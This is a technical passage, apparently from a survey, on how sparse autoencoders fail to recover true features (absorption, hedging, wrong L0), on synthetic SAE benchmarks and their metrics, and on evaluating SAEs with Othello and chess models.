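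Absorption can also occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues found it in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features with a limit of two active latents per input. From the frequencies they give, the true dictionary would need an average of 2.14 latents per input, slightly more than the limit. Full absorption reduces this to 1.90, which is within the limit.

To look for absorption in a language model, they used a property with known labels, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for the first letters of words and trained a probe to read the letter from the activations. They then examined Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind published for this model. One SAE had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead. Its cosine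 similarity to the probe's direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "S" direction.

Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from that latent, zeroing it had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the latent carried the letter information the model used. The similarity is much lower than in the artificial case, probably because the latent also carries other information about the word.

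Chanin and colleagues then counted the words that the probe classified correctly but that did not activate the letter's usual latents, and for which one other latent, aligned with the probe, clearly had the largest effect on the answer. They found such words in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some they trained themselves on two other small models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of them. The count depends on thresholds they chose by inspecting examples, and it is probably too low because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction.

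### Hedging between correlated features

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but a dictionary can also be too small. If a feature has no latent of its own, another latent can lower the reconstruction error by tilting towards it, as the earlier calculation with a single latent showed. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied when this happens, using two perpendicular features of strength 1 in 50 dimensions and an SAE with one latent.

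A latent that tracks feature A can improve the reconstruction by including an estimate of the missing feature B. If B is equally likely whether or not A is active, the estimate can be the same for every input, and the SAE can put it in its constant offset. When the features were independent, the latent pointed exactly along A, and the offset pointed along B with a length of 0.2, the share of inputs on which B was active.

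If A's activity carries information about B, the guess should change when the latent fires. The best correction is roughly the probability of B when A is active minus its probability when A is inactive. Chanin and colleagues tested three cases:

- B occurred only with A, on 20 per cent of A's occurrences. The latent acquired a positive component of B, about a quarter as large as its component of A.
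- B occurred on 20 per cent of inputs with A and 10 per cent of those without. The latent again acquired a positive component of B, but only if the L1 penalty was weak. A latent that includes some of B also fires when B occurs alone, which a strong penalty discourages.
- B occurred on 10 per cent of inputs with A and 20 per cent of those without. The latent acquired a negative component of B, and a stronger penalty didn't help, because a negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often.

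A short calculation reproduces the size of the effect in the strict hierarchy. A was active on 25 per cent of inputs, 20 per cent alone and 5 per cent with B. A latent exactly along A misses B on that 5 per cent, which gives an average squared error of 0.050. Assuming no offset and the same direction for reading and writing, the best single direction is tilted 13 degrees towards B and lowers the error to 0.038. Its component along B is 0.24 times its component along A, close to the quarter that the researchers observed.

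When the features were merely correlated, giving the SAE a second latent eliminated the hedging, and the SAE recovered both features perfectly even with the weak penalty. This fits Conjecture's earlier success with correlated features, since their dictionaries were large enough. In a strict hierarchy, however, a second latent allows absorption instead. The two faults also affect the weights differently. Hedging mixes B about equally into the latent's encoder and decoder directions, whereas absorption subtracts the child from the parent latent's encoder direction and leaves its decoder direction unchanged.

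Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel. The nested design of the Matryoshka SAE discourages absorption, but its small inner dictionary is in effect a narrow SAE and so prone to hedging. In a dataset with one parent and three equally common children, Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionary's loss a weight of 0.25 and obtained an almost perfect result. When the children accompanied 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the parent's occurrences, no single weight suited all three. On Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards improved several *SAEBench* scores over both the ordinary Matryoshka SAE and an SAE without nesting.

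Hedging is harder to identify in a language model, because nobody knows which features lack a latent. The researchers therefore added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then trained both it and an unextended copy further. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should lose the components that the new latents now cover. They measured how much the old latents' directions differed between the two SAEs along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, the result was highest in the narrowest SAEs and never fell to zero.

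In one case, they added a single latent, which came to respond to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such files. Hedging would produce this kind of change. The general measure is less direct evidence than the artificial tests because it counts any movement along the new directions, and an old latent might also move because a new one now represents part of what it used to represent.

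### Wrong features from a wrong L0

Even an SAE with a latent for every feature can mix features together if it is allowed too few active latents per input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) began with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, one of them positively correlated with the other four. Each feature was active on 40 per cent of inputs, so an input had two active features on average (a true L0 of 2). A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five perfectly.

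They then started another SAE from the true dictionary but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of the shared one. When the correlations were negative, the components were negative too. The researchers point out that this would be a serious problem in language, where most topics seldom occur together. A latent for French poetry, for example, might contain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

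The cause is again reconstruction error. Suppose an SAE has latents for two perpendicular features, A and B, but may use only one latent per input. Of every three inputs, one contains only A, one only B, and one both, all at strength 1. Latents that match A and B exactly reconstruct the first two inputs perfectly but miss one feature in the third, for a total squared error of 1. If B's latent tilts 32 degrees towards A, it reconstructs B alone less well but the combination much better, and the total error falls to 0.38. The tilted latent's cosine similarity to B is only 0.85.

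A larger dataset had 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. One trained at 18 mixed some of them but still had many correct latents, and one trained at 5 had none. Yet the SAE trained at 5 reconstructed the data better than the true dictionary limited to the same L0, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which would lead them to reject a perfect dictionary whenever the L0 was too low.

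Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so starting from it doesn't protect an SAE. Correcting the L0 later may not help either. An SAE whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the features. Too low an L0 may also have contributed to the absorption in the 12-feature BatchTopK test, where the limit of 2 was just below the true L0 of 2.14.

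One proposed way to find the right L0 without knowing the true features is to minimize the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents. Latents that share components of the same features point in more similar directions, so this average should be lowest when the latents mix features least. In the 50-feature dataset, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs needed less tuning, because their L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

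Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the similarity between latents rose sharply once the L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, tested on more than 100 tasks, also worked best near that L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

The agreement between the two measures is evidence that a very low L0 is harmful in language models too. It is weaker evidence that 200 is the right value, because the similarity for Gemma stayed near its minimum over a wide range. The researchers recommend their measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. In their work on absorption, Chanin and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's first-letter latents had the best F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and that the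 best value differed from letter to letter. *Sparse but Wrong* also reports signs that, at an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents fire too often while others fire too rarely. A language-model SAE may therefore have no single L0 that suits all its latents, whereas an artificial dataset has one true L0 by construction.

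## Do current sparse autoencoders recover thousands of planted features?

Most of the datasets described so far had a handful of features and a single complication, but two tests from 2026 plant thousands of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features and combines correlations, hierarchies and superposition. Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 independent features into 100 dimensions. When some features are much rarer than others, no SAE in either paper recovers every feature, and the two papers reach different conclusions about which SAE design is best.

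### How SynthSAEBench-16k works

The program first draws 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions and pushes them slightly apart with 100 steps of gradient descent. They still overlap, with an average cosine similarity of 0.15 between each feature and its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

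To make an activation vector, the program then takes four steps:

1. It chooses the active features by comparing normal random draws with thresholds, as in the smaller datasets. The thresholds set the frequencies, which range from 40 per cent of inputs for the commonest feature to 0.05 per cent for the rarest. Frequency falls roughly with the square root of a feature's rank, a gentle version of Zipf's law for words. The draws share 25 random components, so the features are correlated, but only weakly. The published settings imply a typical correlation between two draws of about 0.05 in either direction.
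2. It enforces a hierarchy. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each root has four children, each child has four of its own, and so does each grandchild, for 85 features per tree. A child can be active only with its parent, and no two siblings can be active together. If several pass their thresholds, the program keeps one at random.
3. It gives each active feature a strength, which averages 5 for the commonest features and 4 for the rarest. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
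4. It adds up the directions, scaled by their strengths, and adds a small fixed offset.

An average input has 34 active features. The resulting vectors have an average length of 28, like those in one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these vectors, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. Ideally, each SAE would learn the 4,096 most common features. The program fills the trees from the top down in order of frequency, so these are the top three levels of every tree (2,688 features) and 1,408 features from the bottom level. The other 6,784 bottom-level features would have no latents, but their parents would, which encourages hedging. An average input has 34 active features, of which about 25 are among the 4,096 most common, so about nine would have no latent.

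### What each design recovers

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso publish scores for five designs, averaged over five training runs each:

| Design | F1 at L0 = 20 | F1 at L0 = 25 | MCC at L0 = 25 | Uniqueness at L0 = 25 | Explained variance at L0 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
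| Standard L1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Random latents would have an MCC of about 0.15, so every design has learned a good deal. The uniqueness scores are less impressive, because random latents would score about 0.88. Matching Pursuit scores lower than that, which means many of its latents duplicate one another. The Matryoshka SAE has the best F1, MCC and uniqueness, but its average similarity of 0.79 corresponds to an angle of 38 degrees between a latent and its feature.

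For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a supervised probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97. The comparison favors the probes, because they learned from labels and each had its own tuned threshold, whereas an SAE latent counts as active at any strength above zero. Still, the results show that a simple linear probe can detect almost any of these features from the activations, so the SAEs' errors don't come from missing information.

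The L0 determines which kind of error dominates. As it rises from 15 to 45, latents miss fewer activations of their features but fire more often when those features are absent, so recall improves and precision falls. BatchTopK and JumpReLU have clearly better F1 scores at an L0 of 20 than at 25, even though 25 is the true number of active features among the 4,096 most common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption. Absorption reduces the number of active latents an SAE needs, so the surplus ones presumably fire in the wrong places. The Matryoshka SAE, whose design discourages absorption, does better at 25.

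The ranking is stable when the researchers change the frequencies, correlations or tree depth. A wider spread of strengths raises the MCC because it makes directions easier to learn, but it lowers F1 because it produces weak activations that are hard to tell from interference. With the widest spread, the standard L1 SAE has the best MCC, and the researchers don't know why.

The benchmark may also suit the Matryoshka design unusually well. The smallest of its nested dictionaries has 128 latents, and the 128 most common features are the roots of the 128 trees. The test with deeper trees kept both numbers at 128, so it doesn't rule out this advantage.

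### What the true dictionary would score

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) includes in its comparison a "perfect oracle", a dictionary of the 4,096 most common true directions with their exact activity. The oracle's MCC and F1 are 1 by construction.

The paper doesn't give the oracle's explained variance, but the benchmark's settings suggest it is roughly three quarters. The oracle leaves out about nine active features per input, with strengths of about 4.5, which contribute roughly 9 × 4.5² ≈ 180 to the vector's total squared length of about 28² ≈ 780. The trained SAEs explain between 77 and 84 per cent of the variance. Choosing by explained variance would therefore probably favour an SAE with wrong features over the oracle, and would certainly favour Matching Pursuit.

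Training doesn't lead to the oracle either, because hedging lowers the error even when a latent fires on exactly the right inputs. Suppose a parent feature always occurs with exactly one of four children, each equally often, and none of the children has a latent. All five directions are perpendicular and all strengths are 1. A latent with the parent's direction misses the child every time, so the squared error is 1. Adding a quarter of each child's direction to the latent lowers the error to 0.75. The latent still fires exactly when the parent is active, so its F1 is 1, but its cosine similarity to the parent is only 0.89.

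A measurement on the benchmark supports this. One of the benchmark's creators describes, in the comments on their 2026 post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, giving a 4,096-latent decoder the true activity of the features and training only its directions, which produced an MCC of about 0.87. A narrow SAE trained to minimise squared error is therefore unlikely to exceed 0.87, however good its encoder, and the Matryoshka SAE's 0.79 is closer to the practical limit than to 1.

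Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the shortage of latents a fair part of the problem to solve. They also argue that the failures can't come from the linear representation hypothesis being false, since every feature here is a direction by construction. That holds for these data, but the hypothesis could be false in a language model and be a further source of error there.

The oracle can also test the proxy metrics that researchers use when they have no true features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the benchmark, with MCCs from 0.56 to 0.79, and gave them artificial versions of three tests from *SAEBench*:

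- Sparse probing tracked the MCC fairly well, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 on features or combinations that the SAEs should have learned. However, it saturates. With 16 latents per probe, almost every SAE detected single features with an accuracy above 99 per cent, whatever its MCC.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that has learned to rely on an unwanted feature, then switches off the latents most associated with that feature and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the usual setting of 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle. At 500 latents, SAEs with a higher MCC tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64).
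- Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off a few latents damages the probe for one concept but spares the probes for related ones. At 10 latents, it had essentially no correlation with the MCC.

Chanin recommends abandoning the last two. The evidence is stronger against spurious correlation removal, which ranks the true dictionary below flawed ones and so can't be measuring recovery.

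### Better reconstruction from worse features

Matching Pursuit has the highest explained variance of the five designs and the lowest F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features but varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, explained variance fell in the other four designs but rose in Matching Pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell.

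The likely cause is that this design selects its latents one at a time, so at each step it can pick a latent that only happens to resemble what the earlier ones left unexplained.

Such chance alignments help more in fewer dimensions. In 256 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.22 to any given vector, so subtracting that direction's contribution removes about 5 per cent of the vector's squared length, even if the direction means nothing. In 1,536 dimensions, it removes less than 1 per cent, and the difference adds up over 25 choices.

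Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that a more powerful encoder can overfit, and suggest that this is why the simple encoder of ordinary SAEs has been hard to beat. Strengthening the correlations between features had a similar but weaker effect. Most designs explained more variance, but their F1 scores fell slightly, as one would expect if latents mix features that occur together.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

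Korznikov and colleagues made their data simpler in every respect except the ratio of features to dimensions. Their features have no hierarchy and no correlations, and their strengths are scattered around 1. The SAEs have exactly as many latents as there are features, and their L0 is set to 20, the true average number of active features. The test is difficult because it has 32 times as many features as dimensions, a ratio common in SAEs for language models. Earlier artificial tests typically had about twice as many features as dimensions.

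In the first version, every feature is active on 0.625 per cent of inputs. By the usual 0.8 cut-off, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered only 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, yet these three SAEs each explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

A dictionary of random directions would come close to that figure. Among 3,200 random directions unrelated to the features, the 20 nearest to any activation vector have an average cosine similarity to it of about 0.28. If we add those 20 together, their components along the vector sum to 20 × 0.28 = 5.6. Their sideways components point in random directions and partly cancel, so they sum to only about √20 × 0.96 = 4.3. Scaled to the best length, the total explains 5.6² ÷ (5.6² + 4.3²), or about 63 per cent, of the vector's squared length. This estimate isn't in the paper, but it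 suggests that the three failing SAEs gained only a few percentage points from training their directions.

In the second version, the frequencies range from about 3 in a million to 6 per cent. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

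Counting every feature equally makes these results look worse than they are. At these frequencies, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activations, and the most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent. If the recovered features were the most common ones, TopK missed very few activations, but the other three still missed about half.

### Why the two tests rank designs differently

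The Matryoshka SAE is the best design in one paper and among the worst in the other. The tests differ in several ways:

| | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Average similarity to the nearest other feature | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Active features per input | 34 | 20 |
| Dependence between features | Weak correlations, 128 trees | None |
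| Latents per feature | 0.25 | 1 |
| Main scores | MCC and F1 | Share of features with a similarity above 0.8 |
| Plain TopK tested | No | Yes |

Hierarchy is a plausible explanation. The nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE encourage it to learn general features before specific ones, which should help when the features form trees. When all features are independent and equally common, there are no general features to learn first, but the small inner dictionaries still have to reconstruct the whole vector. They can do this only by mixing features.

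However, hierarchy can't be the whole explanation. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench-16k, and the Matryoshka SAE again came last. At an L0 of 20, the mean best similarity was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. At an L0 of 100, TopK reached 0.83 and Matryoshka 0.38.

The number of latents probably matters here. The paper doesn't state it for these runs. But if the score is an average over all 16,384 features, as in the main experiment, 4,096 latents could not have produced 0.83, since even perfect ones would score only about 0.35. In that case, the SAEs must have been much wider than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend. The scores also differ in that the MCC of a narrow SAE excludes the features it missed, so a preference for common, general features lowers the MCC less than it would lower an average over all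 features.

Training settings may matter too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU's settings for artificial data and gave the Matryoshka SAE an extra loss term that revives dead latents separately in each inner dictionary. Neither paper varies width, score and training settings one at a time, so the ranking of the designs is still unsettled.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because its hard limit of 20 latents on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. But that limit doesn't match the data, in which the number of active features varies, mostly between 11 and 29. Unlike TopK, BatchTopK can adjust to that variation.

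On SynthSAEBench-16k at an L0 of 20, TopK explained 90 per cent of the variance and BatchTopK 80 per cent. Absorption and hedging arise because a wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the true one, but here the SAE with the worse features also reconstructed the data worse. This suggests that its training got stuck before reaching a good solution. If so, better training could fix the problem without a new objective. Korznikov and colleagues don't treat TopK as a general remedy. They call its advantage an artefact of the simplified data, because on a language model, partly random SAEs matched its scores at least as easily as those of other designs.

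### Could any encoder find the active features?

A sparse autoencoder must recover the features' directions and also activate its latents on the right inputs, but Korznikov and colleagues didn't score whether the latents were active on the right inputs. In such a crowded space, even the true dictionary might fail at this. The following calculations are approximate and don't come from either paper.

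In 100 dimensions, each active feature adds interference of about 0.1, with a random sign, to every other feature's reading. With 20 active features, the typical error is about 0.48, while the true strength of an active feature is about 1. Almost 60 of the 3,180 inactive features will have a false reading above 1. An encoder that had the true directions and kept the 20 largest readings would choose only about 7 of the 20 active features. Other reading directions would not help much, because the features are spread evenly over the space. TopK may therefore have learned nearly every direction correctly while most of its latents were active on the wrong inputs.

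Active features are much easier to distinguish from inactive ones in SynthSAEBench-16k. Typical interference is about 1, while active features have strengths of 4 to 5, so practically no inactive feature reaches a reading that high by chance. This is consistent with the success of the supervised probes.

A slower method than a one-step encoder could do better. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, has a rule of thumb for how many dimensions such a method needs. To find k active features among N, it needs about

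2k ln(N ÷ k)

For Korznikov and colleagues' data, this is 2 × 20 × ln(160), or about 203 dimensions, twice the 100 available. For SynthSAEBench-16k, it is 2 × 34 × ln(482), or about 420 dimensions, below the 768 available.

The rule assumes random, known directions, no noise, a k that is small compared with N, and a method that searches for the solution with the smallest L1 norm separately for each input. It also somewhat overestimates the dimensions needed at these sizes. A sharper version of the theory, for strengths that can't be negative, gives about 117 and 250 dimensions. The first dataset still has slightly too few, but inputs with fewer active features than average would be solvable.

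The rule doesn't determine whether an SAE can learn the directions. TopK learns them, at least when all features are equally common, so the data doesn't explain why the other designs miss them. A low F1 on the same data wouldn't count against an SAE, because no ordinary encoder could avoid it. But on SynthSAEBench-16k, both the rule and the probes indicate that the active features can be found, so a low F1 there counts against the SAE.

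### Newer designs

The benchmark's creators had a much better score within weeks of its release. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, repeatedly proposed, programmed and tested changes to the Matryoshka SAE, with occasional suggestions from the author. The F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised probes, and the MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84, close to the 0.87 reached with perfect activity.

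The most novel change, based on a 2010 method called LISTA, corrects the encoder's first estimate before the final latents are chosen. The SAE reconstructs the vector, runs the error through the encoder, and adds 0.3 times the result to the first estimate. Like Matching Pursuit, this lets the encoder respond to the part of the vector not yet reconstructed, and it has the same weakness. One correction worked best, while more than three raised the explained variance but made the latents track the true features less well. Other changes included lowering the L0 gradually during training and sorting the latents by frequency, so that common features end up in the smallest inner dictionary.

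In a comment on the post, Bussmann, who had independently set Claude the same task, reported an F1 of 0.989 from a different method. After the SAE encodes a vector, the method tests each active latent and switches it off if removing it would not make the reconstruction noticeably worse. A higher score than the linear probes' is plausible because a probe reads each feature separately, whereas this check accounts for what the other latents already explain. The result also suggests that many errors in ordinary SAEs are false positives that a simple check can remove.

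These results show that a narrow SAE can detect almost all of its features correctly on data of this kind, which the original paper gave little reason to expect. They don't show that the new designs are better in general, because Claude selected its changes by their scores on one fixed dataset. The author suspects that some of the changes fit that dataset's settings, and he planned to repeat the tests on artificial datasets with different frequencies and correlations.

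## What do networks trained on board games show?

Researchers design artificial activations to be linear and sparse. A network trained to predict moves in a board game instead learns its own internal variables, as a language model does, but researchers can still check an SAE's latents against the exact board position at every step.

### The Othello and chess networks

Most of this research uses two networks built like small language models, each with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. They learned only from written records of games, without being given the rules.

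In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network OthelloGPT learned from 20 million games in which a program played random legal moves for both sides. Each token stands for the square played in one move. The network ChessGPT learned from 16 million human games on the website Lichess. It processes standard chess notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", one character at a time, so a move takes several tokens.

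Both networks almost always predict legal moves (99.99 per cent of the time in Othello and 99.8 per cent in chess), and probes can read nearly the whole board from their activations.

Replaying a game by the rules gives the contents of every square after each move, so the labels depend on neither the network nor the SAE. But the experimenter still has to choose how to label the pieces. The networks predict moves for both players in turn, and linear probes work well only if pieces are labeled "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "theirs" instead of "white" and "black".

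### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, turned these labels into a benchmark. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, each with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, on the residual stream after the sixth layer, where probes read the board accurately. They used only activations from just before White's move, so that "mine" always meant White. In chess, these activations come from the full stop after the move number. Partway through a move, such as at the "f" in "Nf3", there is no clear board position to label.

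The benchmark consists of board-state properties, which are yes-or-no questions about a position, such as "Is there a white knight on f3?" Chess has 768 of these, for 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares, and Othello has 128, for two colours of disc. For chess, the benchmark also includes about 140 strategic properties. Sixty-four concern the squares that the opponent threatens, and another 64 concern the squares that the player can legally move to. The other dozen concern the whole board, such as whether the player is in check. The benchmark has no strategic properties for Othello because the Othello network learned from random play.

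Coverage measures how well single latents match single properties. A latent counts as active when its strength exceeds a fraction t of the highest strength it reaches anywhere in the data. Then

coverage = the average, over all properties, of the best F1 score that any latent achieves

The researchers try values of t from 0 to 0.9 and report the highest coverage. An SAE scores 1 if it has a perfect detector for every property.

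Take 1,000 positions, 200 of which have a white knight on f3, and an SAE with four relevant latents. These counts are invented:

| Latent | Positions where active | Of these, with the knight | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| B | 70 | 68 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| C | 60 | 59 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| D | 50 | 49 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Latent A has the highest F1, so this property counts as 0.57 in the average. The other three latents don't affect the average, although each is almost always right when active.

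Board reconstruction measures how much of the position all the latents reveal together. On 1,000 games, the researchers find every property that each latent detects with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property holds whenever at least one of its precise latents is active. For each position, they compare the predicted pieces with the actual ones:

F1 = 2 × correctly predicted pieces ÷ (predicted pieces + actual pieces)

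If a position has 14 pieces to find, and the latents predict 12, of which 11 are right, the F1 is 22 ÷ 26, or 0.85. Empty squares don't count toward the F1. The board reconstruction score is the average F1 over positions.

In the example, the precision rule discards latent A but keeps B, C and D. If those three are never active together, they cover 180 positions, 176 of which have the knight. Their combined precision is 0.98, their recall is 0.88 and their F1 is 0.93, compared with 0.57 for the best single latent.

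In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the benchmark, Karvonen explains that studies of chess experts partly inspired the precision rule. Experts remember realistic positions well but random arrangements badly, which suggests that they store patterns of pieces, and a network might do the same. Karvonen calls the 0.95 threshold arbitrary. He gives the example of a latent for which 98 per cent of the positions that activate it have a white knight on f3, and 79 per cent have a black bishop on g4. When the latent exceeds half its maximum strength, the figure for the bishop rises to 98 per cent, so at that level the latent detects both pieces precisely.

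### What the SAEs recovered

The table gives the best score any SAE reached for the contents of the squares. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on networks of the same design with random weights, and used the labels to train linear probes.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
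| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs clearly found information that the networks had acquired in training. However, the probes recovered almost everything from the same activations, which shows that the SAEs missed some of it. An appendix to the paper gives lower figures for the chess SAEs, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, without explaining the difference. Those figures would widen the gap between the SAEs and the probes.

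The chess coverage score is more impressive than the Othello score, although the two are similar. An Othello board starts with 4 discs and ends with up to 64, so a typical square holds one of White's discs about 27 per cent of the time over a whole game. For that property, a latent that was always active would have a precision of 0.27, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.4. The best Othello SAE scores only about 0.1 higher. The SAEs on the random Othello network scored below 0.4, presumably because sparsity penalties discourage latents that are always active. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 properties can hold at once, so an always-active latent would have an average F1 of at most 0.08. This estimate isn't in the paper.

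The precision rule removes this problem from board reconstruction, since an always-active latent is far too imprecise to count. The remaining 0.08 for the random Othello network probably comes from the latest token. Even random weights preserve which square the opponent has just played on, and that square must now hold the opponent's disc. Correctly predicting that disc and nothing else on every board would score about 0.08 on average over a game. In chess, the latest token is always a full stop, which carries no information about the position, and the random network scores 0.01.

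In chess, an SAE can also score points by using the token's position in the text, which indicates how early it is in the game, when most pieces are still on their starting squares. Karvonen and colleagues therefore leave out pieces on their starting squares. Otherwise, an SAE on the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, would score 0.52 instead of 0.01. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites this case to show why such tests need controls for surface information.

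The strategic properties vary much more than the contents of the squares:

| Property | Probe, trained network | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | Reconstruction, trained | Reconstruction, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| An en passant capture is available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
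| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| There is a pinned piece | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The queen scores are high but provide almost no evidence, because the random network scores nearly as well. Players usually lose their queens late in the game, so a latent can score well just by responding to the length of the text. Coverage for "can give check" is also barely above the random network's, even though the probe shows that the trained network contains most of the information.

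A piece is pinned if it can't move without exposing its king. The SAEs detect pins poorly, but so does the probe, which means the cause may be in the network rather than the SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that ChessGPT doesn't represent pins linearly, and say that further experiments are needed to determine whether it represents them at all.

Comparing a trained network with a random one doesn't rule out every shortcut. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, so a latent could score 1.00 for "in check" by responding to the plus sign on Black's last move. The trained network could have learned to carry that symbol forward without tracking the board, whereas a random network would not. En passant is stronger evidence of board tracking because the notation doesn't announce in advance that this special pawn capture is available. The capture is available only immediately after an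 enemy pawn has moved two squares and landed beside one of the player's pawns. An SAE trained without labels has a latent that detects when it is available with an F1 of 0.90.

### Why whole boards are easier than single squares

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage in both games. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to latents that detect combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a latent is precise for both pieces, but it misses every position that has only one of them.

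Training an SAE for sparsity encourages latents for combinations of pieces, much as it encourages absorption. If the pawn is on e4 in 30 per cent of positions, the knight is on f3 in 20 per cent, and both are there in 15 per cent, an SAE with one latent per piece has an average of 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 active latents per position. With one latent for the pawn alone, one for the knight alone and one for both, the average would fall to 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.35.

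Together, the three latents still reveal both pieces perfectly, so reconstruction stays at 1. But the best single detector of the pawn now has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, and the best for the knight has 0.75 and 0.86. Coverage of these two properties falls from 1 to 0.76. If pieces combine in many ways, each latent accounts for a smaller share of a piece's appearances, and coverage falls further.

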